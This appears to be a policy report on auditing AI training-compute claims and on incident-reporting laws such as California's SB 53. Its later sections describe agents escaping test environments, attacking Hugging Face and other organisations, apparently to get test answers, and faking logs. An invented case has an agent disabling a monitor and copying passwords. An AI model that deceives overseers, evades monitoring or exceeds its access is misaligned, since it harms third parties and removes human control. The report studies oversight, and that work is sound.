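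Agreement between the hardware-based and model-based estimates of training compute is little or no evidence that they are correct if the hardware estimate uses the developer's figure for model FLOP utilisation. Developers usually calculate that figure from the number of tokens processed per second and the number of parameters, so the hardware estimate largely repeats the model-based one. If the developer has understated the number of parameters, both estimates will be too low by the same proportion. The auditor should get utilisation from the chips' own counters, or at least find out how the developer calculated it.

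Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, and they treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. An auditor who knows the number of chip-days can use a much tighter test, which is to divide the reported compute by what the chips could have done at full speed. This gives the implied utilisation, which Erben and colleagues report is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. For the invented run, it is 35%. If the developer had reported 6 × 10^24, it would be 17%, low enough to justify questions. A report of 9.5 × 10^24 would give 27%, which looks normal, so the test can catch a developer that halves its figure but not one that lowers it just enough to get below 10^25.

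The form also doesn't always provide the right inputs for the formulas. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens, going through them 164 times, so the correct D is about 10 trillion. An auditor who instead used the 61 billion reported as the training data size would get a result 164 times too low. The estimate can also be too high for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The form records the total number of parameters, but Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active ones. If a fifth are active, using the total makes the estimate five times too high.

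### Definitions near a threshold

An honest developer can report compute above or below a threshold, depending on which definition it uses. In an invented example of a slightly smaller run, the figures in units of 10^24 FLOP are 9.0 for the main run by formula, 0.9 for recomputation, 0.4 for work repeated after crashes, 0.5 for fine-tuning, 1.2 for private synthetic data and 1.5 for experiments.

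| What the developer counts | Total (10^24 FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Main run and fine-tuning | 9.5 | no |
| The same, plus recomputation and repeated work | 10.8 | yes |
| Main run, fine-tuning and private synthetic data | 10.7 | yes |
| Everything | 13.5 | yes |

The third row follows the Commission's guidelines, but these let developers leave out publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. If the developer published its synthetic data, its total would fall to 9.5, and the same model would be below the threshold.

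Distillation allows a larger reduction in reported compute. A developer can train a big model and then use its outputs to teach a smaller one, and the guidelines don't require the developer to include the big model's training in the small one's total. Counting all of it for each small model would arguably be unfair, since one big model can teach dozens of them. But leaving it out means that a low figure can be correct and still give a poor idea of what the small model can do.

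*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends itemised reports, which would solve much of this problem. With the six components above, a regulator could calculate the total under any of these definitions, or one it adopts later. It couldn't calculate the other totals from the 9.5 alone.

### The records behind the number

The source records for a training run come from several systems and companies.

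| Record | What it can show | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | which job ran on which chips, and when | developer or cloud provider |
| Chip telemetry | how busy each chip was | developer or cloud provider |
| Cloud bill | how much chip time the developer paid for | cloud provider, with a copy at the developer |
| Power readings | when a group of chips was working hard | data-centre operator or electricity company |
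| Checkpoints | number of parameters and progress of the training | developer |
| Purchase records | how many chips the developer bought | seller, with a copy at the developer |

None of these records is enough by itself. The scheduler log lists each job under the name the developer gave it, so a training run could appear as "test 12". A cloud bill usually includes chips the developer reserved but didn't use. Power readings can show that chips were busy but not what they were calculating. Purchase records set an upper limit on the number of chips the developer owns, but they don't cover chips it rents.

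An auditor can use checkpoints to check the model-based estimate. The auditor can count the parameters in the final checkpoint directly. If that checkpoint also records 625,000 training steps, and the settings file shows 16 million tokens per step, the model processed 10^13 tokens. The settings file could be false, but the auditor could test it by re-running a few steps.

To match two records, the auditor converts them to the same unit and lines them up by site and time. Suppose the scheduler log shows 10,000 chips training from 1 March to 9 April and then idle until 19 April. Each chip, including its share of the cooling, draws 1.2 kW while training and 0.3 kW while idle. The meter should show about 12 MW during the run, with a brief dip after each crash, and about 3 MW afterwards. If it still shows 12 MW from 10 to 19 April, about 100,000 chip-days are missing from the log, enough for 3.5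 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

Records are much harder to falsify consistently when different companies control them. A developer that rents its chips would need the cloud provider's help to change both the log and the bill. A developer that owns its data centre may control every record except the chip seller's invoices and the electricity company's meter readings, so the auditor should get those directly from the seller and the electricity company. Erben and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the AI Act authorises regulators to obtain data from cloud providers.

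The energy figure in the EU's form may not be an independent check on reported compute, because developers who don't know their actual energy consumption can estimate it from the computational resources they used. If a developer multiplies its reported chip-days by the energy each chip uses per day, the energy figure will match the chip-days even if they are wrong.

### Accounting for every chip-day

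Matching records can confirm a run that the developer has declared. To find out whether it also did a run that it hasn't declared, the auditor can use compute accounting, which starts from everything the chips could have done:

capacity = verified declared uses + idle time + unexplained remainder

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, a verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. The paper is mainly about agreements between states, but a national regulator could also use the method.

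Here is an invented account for a cluster of 20,000 chips over 90 days:

| | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,800,000 |
| Declared training run | 400,000 |
| Answering customers' requests | 700,000 |
| Experiments | 250,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 270,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 180,000 |

At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, a chip performs about 3.46 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days. The remainder is enough for only 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the other entries are correct, the developer can't have used it for an undeclared run above the threshold in those 90 days.

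However, this conclusion could change with the number format or the length of the run. With 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' peak speed, the same remainder would be enough for 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP. The combined remainders from two such quarters in a row would also be enough, since a developer can save a checkpoint in March and continue in April. The auditor should therefore assume the fastest format the chips support and add up the remainders over the longest plausible duration of a run.

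The acceptable remainder also becomes a smaller share of capacity as clusters grow. In this example, 289,000 chip-days are 16% of capacity, but for 100,000 chips over 90 days they are 3.2%, which ordinary gaps in the logs could easily exceed. A threshold of 10^26 would allow a remainder ten times as large, so compute accounting is better suited to finding very large runs than to enforcing the EU's current threshold at a company with a huge cluster.

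A developer that wants to hide a run must either leave its chip time unaccounted for or attribute it to something else, for example by overstating the chip time spent on customers. Compute accounting thus turns an omission into an overstatement, which is easier to find. The auditor can sample the declared uses in proportion to their chip-days and ask for evidence that each sampled use happened. She should also check reported idle time against the power readings.

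Nuclear inspectors use similar arithmetic. They add a plant's opening stock of nuclear material to its receipts, subtract its shipments and closing stock, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". At a large plant, a small percentage error in measurement can hide a dangerous loss. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, and an auditor of a large cluster would need additional evidence for the same reason.

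Unlike plutonium, which inspectors can weigh again if they doubt the figure for the closing stock, last March's chip-days can't be measured again. An auditor who wasn't collecting evidence at the time therefore has to rely on old records. Capacity, however, is easy to calculate once the auditor knows how many chips there are.

Serving customers is the largest entry in the account and one of the hardest to verify, because it involves millions of short requests. If the developer overstated this entry by 140,000 chip-days, the hidden time and the remainder together would be enough for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart suggest placing the chips that serve customers in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train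 a model together. An inspector could then check the cables instead of the requests. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring.

### Re-running part of the declared work

An auditor can check that a declared training job happened by repeating some of it. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the data, code and settings for the next interval. It calculates a cryptographic hash of each file and gives the hashes to the auditor immediately. After the run, the auditor picks a few intervals at random. For each one, she loads the checkpoint from the start of the interval, runs the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. She also notes how much chip time the steps took.

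The results may not match to the last digit, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order. The auditor has to decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

Re-running a sample of the declared work takes relatively little computing. In the invented account, a developer that wanted to hide 289,000 chip-days could put 180,000 in the remainder but would have to disguise the other 109,000, approximately, as declared work. If it left the idle-time figure unchanged, about 8% of the 1,350,000 declared chip-days would be false. A random sample of 36 pieces of declared work, drawn in proportion to their chip-days, would have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. If each piece takes 400 chip-days to re-run, the sample would take 14,400 chip-days, or about two weeks on 1,000 chips.

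The developer could defeat this check by overstating the chip time of every real job by about 9% instead of inventing whole jobs. Each re-run would then reproduce the right result slightly faster than logged, and the developer could attribute the difference to ordinary variation in speed. To catch this, the auditor would need precise timings on the same kind of chips in the same arrangement. Finding that re-runs are 9% faster on average would be more informative than any single timing.

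For large training runs, partial re-running is still a proposal. Scher and Thiergart think that rival states would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's code and data, which they call "a tall order". A national regulator might be able to use the developer's own chips with an inspector present. The inspector would have to make sure that the chips repeat the calculation rather than copy the stored answer.

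### Signed records

A digital signature can show who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. In some designs, the training software or the chips themselves sign the training records, which makes the records harder to falsify.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a working version in software. A developer sends its data, starting model and settings to a platform that someone else runs. The platform trains the model, hashes the input and output files, records the settings and resource use, and signs the record. The developer can't run its own code there, so it can't directly interfere with the recording. Producing the signed record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

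These tests ran on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. The invented run of 400,000 chip-days would use about 150 million times as much chip time as the longest test. The platform also supports only a few simple kinds of training, and leading AI developers are unlikely to accept a system that rules out their own code. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the platform as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production.

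*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed claims that include the type of chip, the start and end times, and a code for checking that the training log hasn't changed. These fields are useful for a compute audit. Software would verify the claims before admitting a model to a trusted environment. The paper describes the design and a plan for testing it, but reports no results.

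*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware to record training compute. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that sees the data and instructions going in and out. The second processors could combine their records and sign a statement like "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key the processor needs for signing. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions may be less secure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

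Signatures don't help if a record is false when someone signs it, or if a developer leaves a record out of its report. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP under the name "experiment 12", then uses the result as the starting point for a declared run of another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both logs could be accurate and correctly signed, but if the developer reports only the declared run, it leaves out half of the compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer has to include the compute used to produce any existing parameters it builds on. An auditor can look for this omission by checking whether the declared run began with random parameters, as a new model normally would. If it didn't, she needs the signed record of the run that produced the starting parameters, and of each earlier run back to one that began with random parameters. The AIBoMGen platform can't yet link its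 records into such a chain automatically.

### What is ready to use

Of the designs above, only nuclear material accounting has a long record of use at scale, and it doesn't measure compute. Existing tools for AI are mostly ordinary records and calculations.

| Method | State |
|---|---|
| Estimating compute from the model or the chips | in use |
| Scheduler logs, bills and power meters | companies already keep them for other purposes |
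| Counting chips by inspection | possible now, with access to the data centre |
| Compute accounting by an outside auditor | proposal |
| Slow connections for chips that serve customers | proposal based on existing technology |
| Partial re-running of large training runs | proposal |
| Training records signed by software | small prototype |
| Sealed processors that sign compute totals | proposal |

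Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them, but they thought more physical access could often replace missing technology. A regulator that can send inspectors to count chips, read meters and copy logs doesn't have to wait for sealed processors to be developed.

### Undeclared chips

Compute accounting covers only the chips the auditor knows about. At the speed assumed above, an unlisted site with 5,000 chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 58 days, and an account of the developer's main cluster would show nothing unusual. Several smaller sites could also share one run, although the slower connections between them make this harder.

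Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a register of their sales could be fairly complete for new chips. Existing chips are harder to trace because some have already changed hands. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave.

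For rented chips, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. They also suggest looking for models that perform surprisingly well for their reported compute. Unusually good performance is a reasonable basis for choosing whom to investigate, but it is weak evidence of a false report, because a more efficient training method or distillation from a larger model would have the same effect.

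Employees may be the best source on an undeclared training run, since dozens of them would probably have to work on it. Scher and Thiergart recommend protecting whistleblowers, as do Erben and colleagues. A tip about a particular site and month would also let an auditor check the relevant bills and meters instead of accounting for the whole company.

### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to object to some of this access. Someone with a scheduler log can see how a company divides its chips between research and products, and checkpoints are copies of the model. Re-running work done for customers would expose their requests. The AI Act requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, but hackers could still steal files that a regulator stores badly.

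An auditor can reduce the risk by leaving the records with the developer. At first the developer gives her only hashes of the files, which reveal almost nothing about their contents. She later chooses which files to inspect on the developer's premises, and the hashes prevent the developer from rewriting those files after it learns her choice. She can leave with a record of the chip-days, dates and discrepancies without copying the code. This arrangement does little to protect customers' requests, so it would be better to limit the chips' connections than to read those requests.

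Sealed processors would reveal even less, because the regulator would learn only that a model used less than a stated amount of compute. That would be enough to apply a threshold, but it would remove every field that might help someone notice a mistake. Someone would still have to program the processors to include or exclude recomputation, synthetic data and earlier runs, and for a model close to 10^25 FLOP that choice could determine whether it falls below the threshold.

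## What AI incident reports keep and leave out

AI incidents have no agreed definition, whereas developers agree on what an operation is, even though they disagree about which operations to include in a compute total. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some definitions include events that could have caused harm, while others include only events that did. When a law uses one of these definitions as a reporting threshold, the regulator may never learn of an event below it, even if the developer's own records are complete.

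### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
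- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

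The EU AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident". The table compares duties under California law with those of a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice. The California column follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | one of the four above | death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
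| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Required fields | date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, response and root cause, among others |
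| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Published | anonymised and aggregated information, once a year | no duty to publish individual reports |

The EU deadlines in the table come from the code. The Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay", and sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days in a separate article on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

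New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An earlier version tied its definition of an incident to the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopted California's definition. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so officials in Illinois would start with about as little information as those in California.

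The EU's longer list of fields makes a report easier to audit. If a developer has to give a chain of events and a root cause, an auditor can compare each step with the transcripts. A short description may contain so few facts that an auditor has almost nothing to check.

### From transcript to annual total in California

In an invented case set in March 2027, a developer uses an AI agent to maintain its own software. In 40 runs over six days, the agent switches off a monitoring program and writes false entries in the log. In three of those runs, it also copies passwords it has no permission to use. The developer's computers store transcripts of all 40 runs.

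The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so if nobody recognises what the transcripts contain, the developer has nothing to report. Automated monitoring helps but doesn't find everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered problems in running a service, so the share may be quite different for incidents involving deceptive agents.

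Suppose an engineer notices the false log entries, and the safety team writes a 12-page internal finding. The company then has to decide whether the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". One lawyer might say it does because the agent defeated a monitor, while another might disagree because the passwords opened only a test server. If the second lawyer prevails, the Office of Emergency Services receives no report, and its officials have no way of knowing that there was a decision to review.

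The table below shows roughly which fields survive if the company does file a report. "Optional" means the Office learns the fact only if the developer includes it in the description. The statute doesn't specify the fields of the annual report, so the last column is an estimate of the most that is likely to survive.

| Field | Transcripts and logs | Internal finding | Filing | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
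| Date | to the second | six days in March | date | year |
| Developer | exact | exact | exact | lost |
| Model and version | exact | exact | optional | lost |
| What the agent did | every action | summary | short description | category |
| Agent's written reasoning | full text, where kept | extracts | optional | lost |
| Number of runs | 40 | 40, if the team searched for more | optional | lost |
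| Safeguards in place | in the settings | described | optional | lost |
| Why the incident qualifies | absent | the company's judgement | required | category |
| Internal use or released product | exact | exact | required | count |

The reason an incident qualifies isn't in the transcripts, because it is a judgement someone makes after reading them. To check it, an auditor needs the internal finding and any earlier drafts. She should also ask for the findings on incidents the company decided not to report.

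The filing can also go out of date. If the safety team has found only three of the 40 runs when the deadline arrives, it can truthfully report three. The statute allows the developer to amend the report later but doesn't require it to.

From 1 January 2027, the Office has to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The yearly count could therefore rise simply because the Office assigned more staff to read reports from the public.

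Anonymising the incidents will be difficult because so few companies develop models of this size. If the Office reported one incident of deception during internal use, and newspapers had already covered such a case, readers would know which developer it was. The Office therefore has a reason to publish little beyond a total. Outsiders can't request the full filing either, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law, but the Office or the attorney general may send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

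If the first yearly report lists zero incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none happened or whether some did but nobody recognised them, they fell below the threshold, or developers failed to report them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, as saying in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

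Besides incident reports, large developers must send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They submit these confidentially through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to do assessments less rigorously or skip them if a reporting duty depends on those assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

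### The Hugging Face breach and California's threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

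At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting. Mission Local didn't report which part of the definition he meant, but three of the four parts are easy to rule out. The first and third require death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

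That leaves deception, which has three elements. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but there was no public evidence then on whether the agents had tried to hide this. In late August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the concealment element easier to satisfy.

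The exclusion for tests probably doesn't apply. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. (Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", but the exclusion is narrower than that.)

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and they see only a distant connection between it and a future disaster. The statute's list of dangerous conduct includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, so the breach arguably involved conduct the law covers, but perhaps not enough risk of harm on the scale it requires.

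The state's answer is defensible, but other readings are also reasonable. It came before METR's findings about the logs, so the question is worth asking again.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. This doesn't prove that EU law required it to, because companies can notify regulators as a precaution. The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has no equivalent in California's definition, may have made the decision easier. But the EU rules don't require incidents to be independently investigated or developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

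### How low the threshold should be

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This aim is reasonable because a small team can investigate ten serious reports a year, but may overlook them if it receives ten thousand reports, most of them trivial.

Reporting also creates legal risk. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability for what they report, since they may otherwise be reluctant to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, shows why they might worry. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 times that agents had escaped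 the company's control in tests. The state also drew on OpenAI's public disclosures. A lawyer at another AI company could easily conclude that it is safer to volunteer less.

The same lawsuit also gives a reason to require more reporting. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are correct and count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third of them. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

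Arnold and Llerena argue that a government would learn little from a reporting law limited to mass harm, since a disaster on that scale would be in the news anyway. They also object that a developer may have to establish whether a model was deceptive, or whether risk has increased, before it knows if it must report. An investigation after the report should answer those questions.

Reporting near misses also makes it easier to measure whether safety is improving. Suppose agents escape from test environments 100 times a year across the industry, and one escape in 100 causes serious harm. A law that covers only serious harm would produce about one report a year. If better safeguards halved the number of escapes, the chance of a year with no reports would rise from 37% to 61%, so such a year would be weak evidence of improvement. A law that also covered near misses would produce about 100 reports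 before the change and 50 after it, a difference very unlikely to be chance.

That comparison is valid only if developers look equally hard for escapes in both years. A developer that improves its monitoring will find more near misses and may appear less safe, as hospitals with an open reporting culture sometimes do. Regulators shouldn't rank companies by these counts or fine them for high ones.

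Other industries have had to make similar choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses case studies from nine safety-critical industries to examine how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels work, and it includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

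A compromise would be to require a short report for a wide range of events and a detailed one for the most serious. Arnold and Llerena favour something like this, with periodic reports for less urgent events. They also suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and aggregate their reports. This might encourage candour, but the largest loss of information would then happen before the reports reached the regulator, which would receive a number such as 50 near misses and no list to sample from. A law that allows this should also require the company to keep an itemised list and the transcripts, and to let an auditor see them.

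### Common fields and public databases

Besides the reports that laws require, several organisations collect incidents in public databases, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. The criteria cover the harm, the people affected, and technical details such as the model, its data and its task. The framework uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, so a government that adopted both would get detailed reports of incidents but none of near misses.

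The databases don't all use that definition. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", while the AIAAIC Repository includes only events that become public. The OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm.

An auditor can usually answer the framework's questions about who was harmed and how from a news article, but seldom those about the model's version, instructions or safeguards. The developer's transcripts may show every command an agent gave but not what happened to the people affected, so she benefits from having both. If the filing, the transcript index and the public database shared an incident number, she would not have to match them by date and description.

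The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some for causes and others for harms, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A chart of incidents by cause therefore leaves out unclassified incidents, and it will overrepresent famous cases if volunteers classify those first.

Growth in a database's count doesn't show that incidents have become more common, because the count also depends on the share of incidents the database captures. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur in one year and a database captures 10% of them. The next year, 800 occur, but journalists pay more attention and the database captures 20%. Its count rises 60%, from 100 to 160, while the true number falls 20%. The AI Incident Database encourages people to send in more reports, partly through a public leaderboard. This is a good way to find incidents, but it makes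 the trend harder to interpret.

Disclosure dates can also mislead readers about when incidents happened. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites an independent laboratory's finding that agents were probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March 2026. Much of the public record of such behaviour dates from that summer or later, after the Hugging Face breach. A chart of incidents by publication date would therefore show a sudden outbreak, even though the events occurred over a longer period.

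Incident totals also depend on what a database counts as one incident. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents that were deliberately given internet access, and the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A database could record this as one, 10 or 19 incidents. The Hugging Face breach could count as one attack, about 700 participating agents, or roughly 17,600 recorded actions. Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as one documented departure from a rule by one agent or one coordinated group, and they count repetitions of the same departure as part of that incident. Other counting rules would also work, but a database should publish its rule and apply it to old cases before anyone compares counts across years.

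Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how often they occur without the number of agent runs. If runs increase tenfold and incidents double, the rate per run falls by 80%. Only the developers have reliable figures for the number of runs, so that number is self-reported too.

### Proposals to change the rules

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, most of which address a particular loss of information in the reporting chain. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would specify which data developers must preserve, since a recount is impossible without transcripts. It also calls for better attribution of agents, which would help the victim of an attack find out whose model was responsible. For serious cases, it would require an independent investigation, so that the developer's finding would not be the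 only one.

The brief also recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. The limits of that protection matter, as they do for voluntary disclosures to auditors. If a safe harbour protected a company from all consequences of an incident, a careless developer could escape liability by reporting quickly. A narrower rule could stop a regulator from using the report itself as evidence but still let the regulator use the logs.

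The last recommendation is to make developers plan how to fix their failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry. Some leading developers already have a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how they implement or use it.

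The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, treats SB 53 as a first step. It recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and discusses how the state should sort that information. Sorting becomes more important if the reporting threshold falls, because someone has to decide which of many short reports deserve an investigation.

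Eight days later, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts. According to Random Lengths News, the recommendations would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Independent testing could improve the incident data even without a new definition, because testers might find incidents that a developer had missed or chosen not to report.

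OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Industry support may make the law easier to change, but it doesn't settle what developers should have to report. A developer could support a wider definition and still prefer one that lets developers judge whether an event was serious.

Newsom's office says that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to report. This requirement doesn't cover "critical safety incident", the definition that kept the Hugging Face breach out of mandatory reporting, so legislators would have to take up any change to it themselves.

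## Checking incident reports against transcripts and logs

Widening the legal definition of an incident would achieve little if developers couldn't find incidents in their own records. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for cases like the Hugging Face breach, and three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining transcripts of the breach itself. Both investigations started with an incomplete set of transcripts.

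### Anthropic's search of its evaluation runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. By 24 July, staff had identified three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. They notified the three organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July.

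All three incidents happened during exercises in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same company, and the other two were single runs, so the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs.

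A random sample would have been nearly useless here. The probability that 1,000 randomly chosen runs include at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ = 4.2%

Searching every transcript automatically was the right choice because reading a large enough random sample was impractical. A 95% chance of including at least one of the six affected runs would have required sampling about 55,400 of the 141,006 runs (141,006 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)), using the sampling formula for a finite collection). At an hour per transcript, reading them would have taken one person about 30 years of full-time work. Even that sample would have had only a 13% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents, because two of them involved only one run each.

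### The transcripts that the search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the July search had missed. These runs also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its practice target unreachable, tried eight times to exit the task, and then broke into a third party's machine.

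The sampling frame omitted the transcript of the January incident, so an auditor who read all 141,006 transcripts in the frame would not have found the incident, even though the formula gives her a detection probability of 100%. Staff had built the frame from runs in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents happened because people were wrong about which environments were connected, so a frame based on that belief was likely to omit some of the runs that mattered most. It would have been safer to start from every run and use the search to identify which ones had a connection.

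Anthropic said in September that it had used AI agents for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The speed let the affected organisations start repairing their systems sooner. An early count is useful if the developer says which runs it covers and corrects it later, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations and training runs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no other case of similar or worse severity.

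This search is much better evidence than the July one because its frame is far wider and doesn't depend on anyone's belief about internet access. But the result covers only incidents of "similar or worse severity", so it doesn't show how many milder ones there were. Finding the four known incidents again is also a weak test of the search. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and this one's designers already knew what the four looked like.

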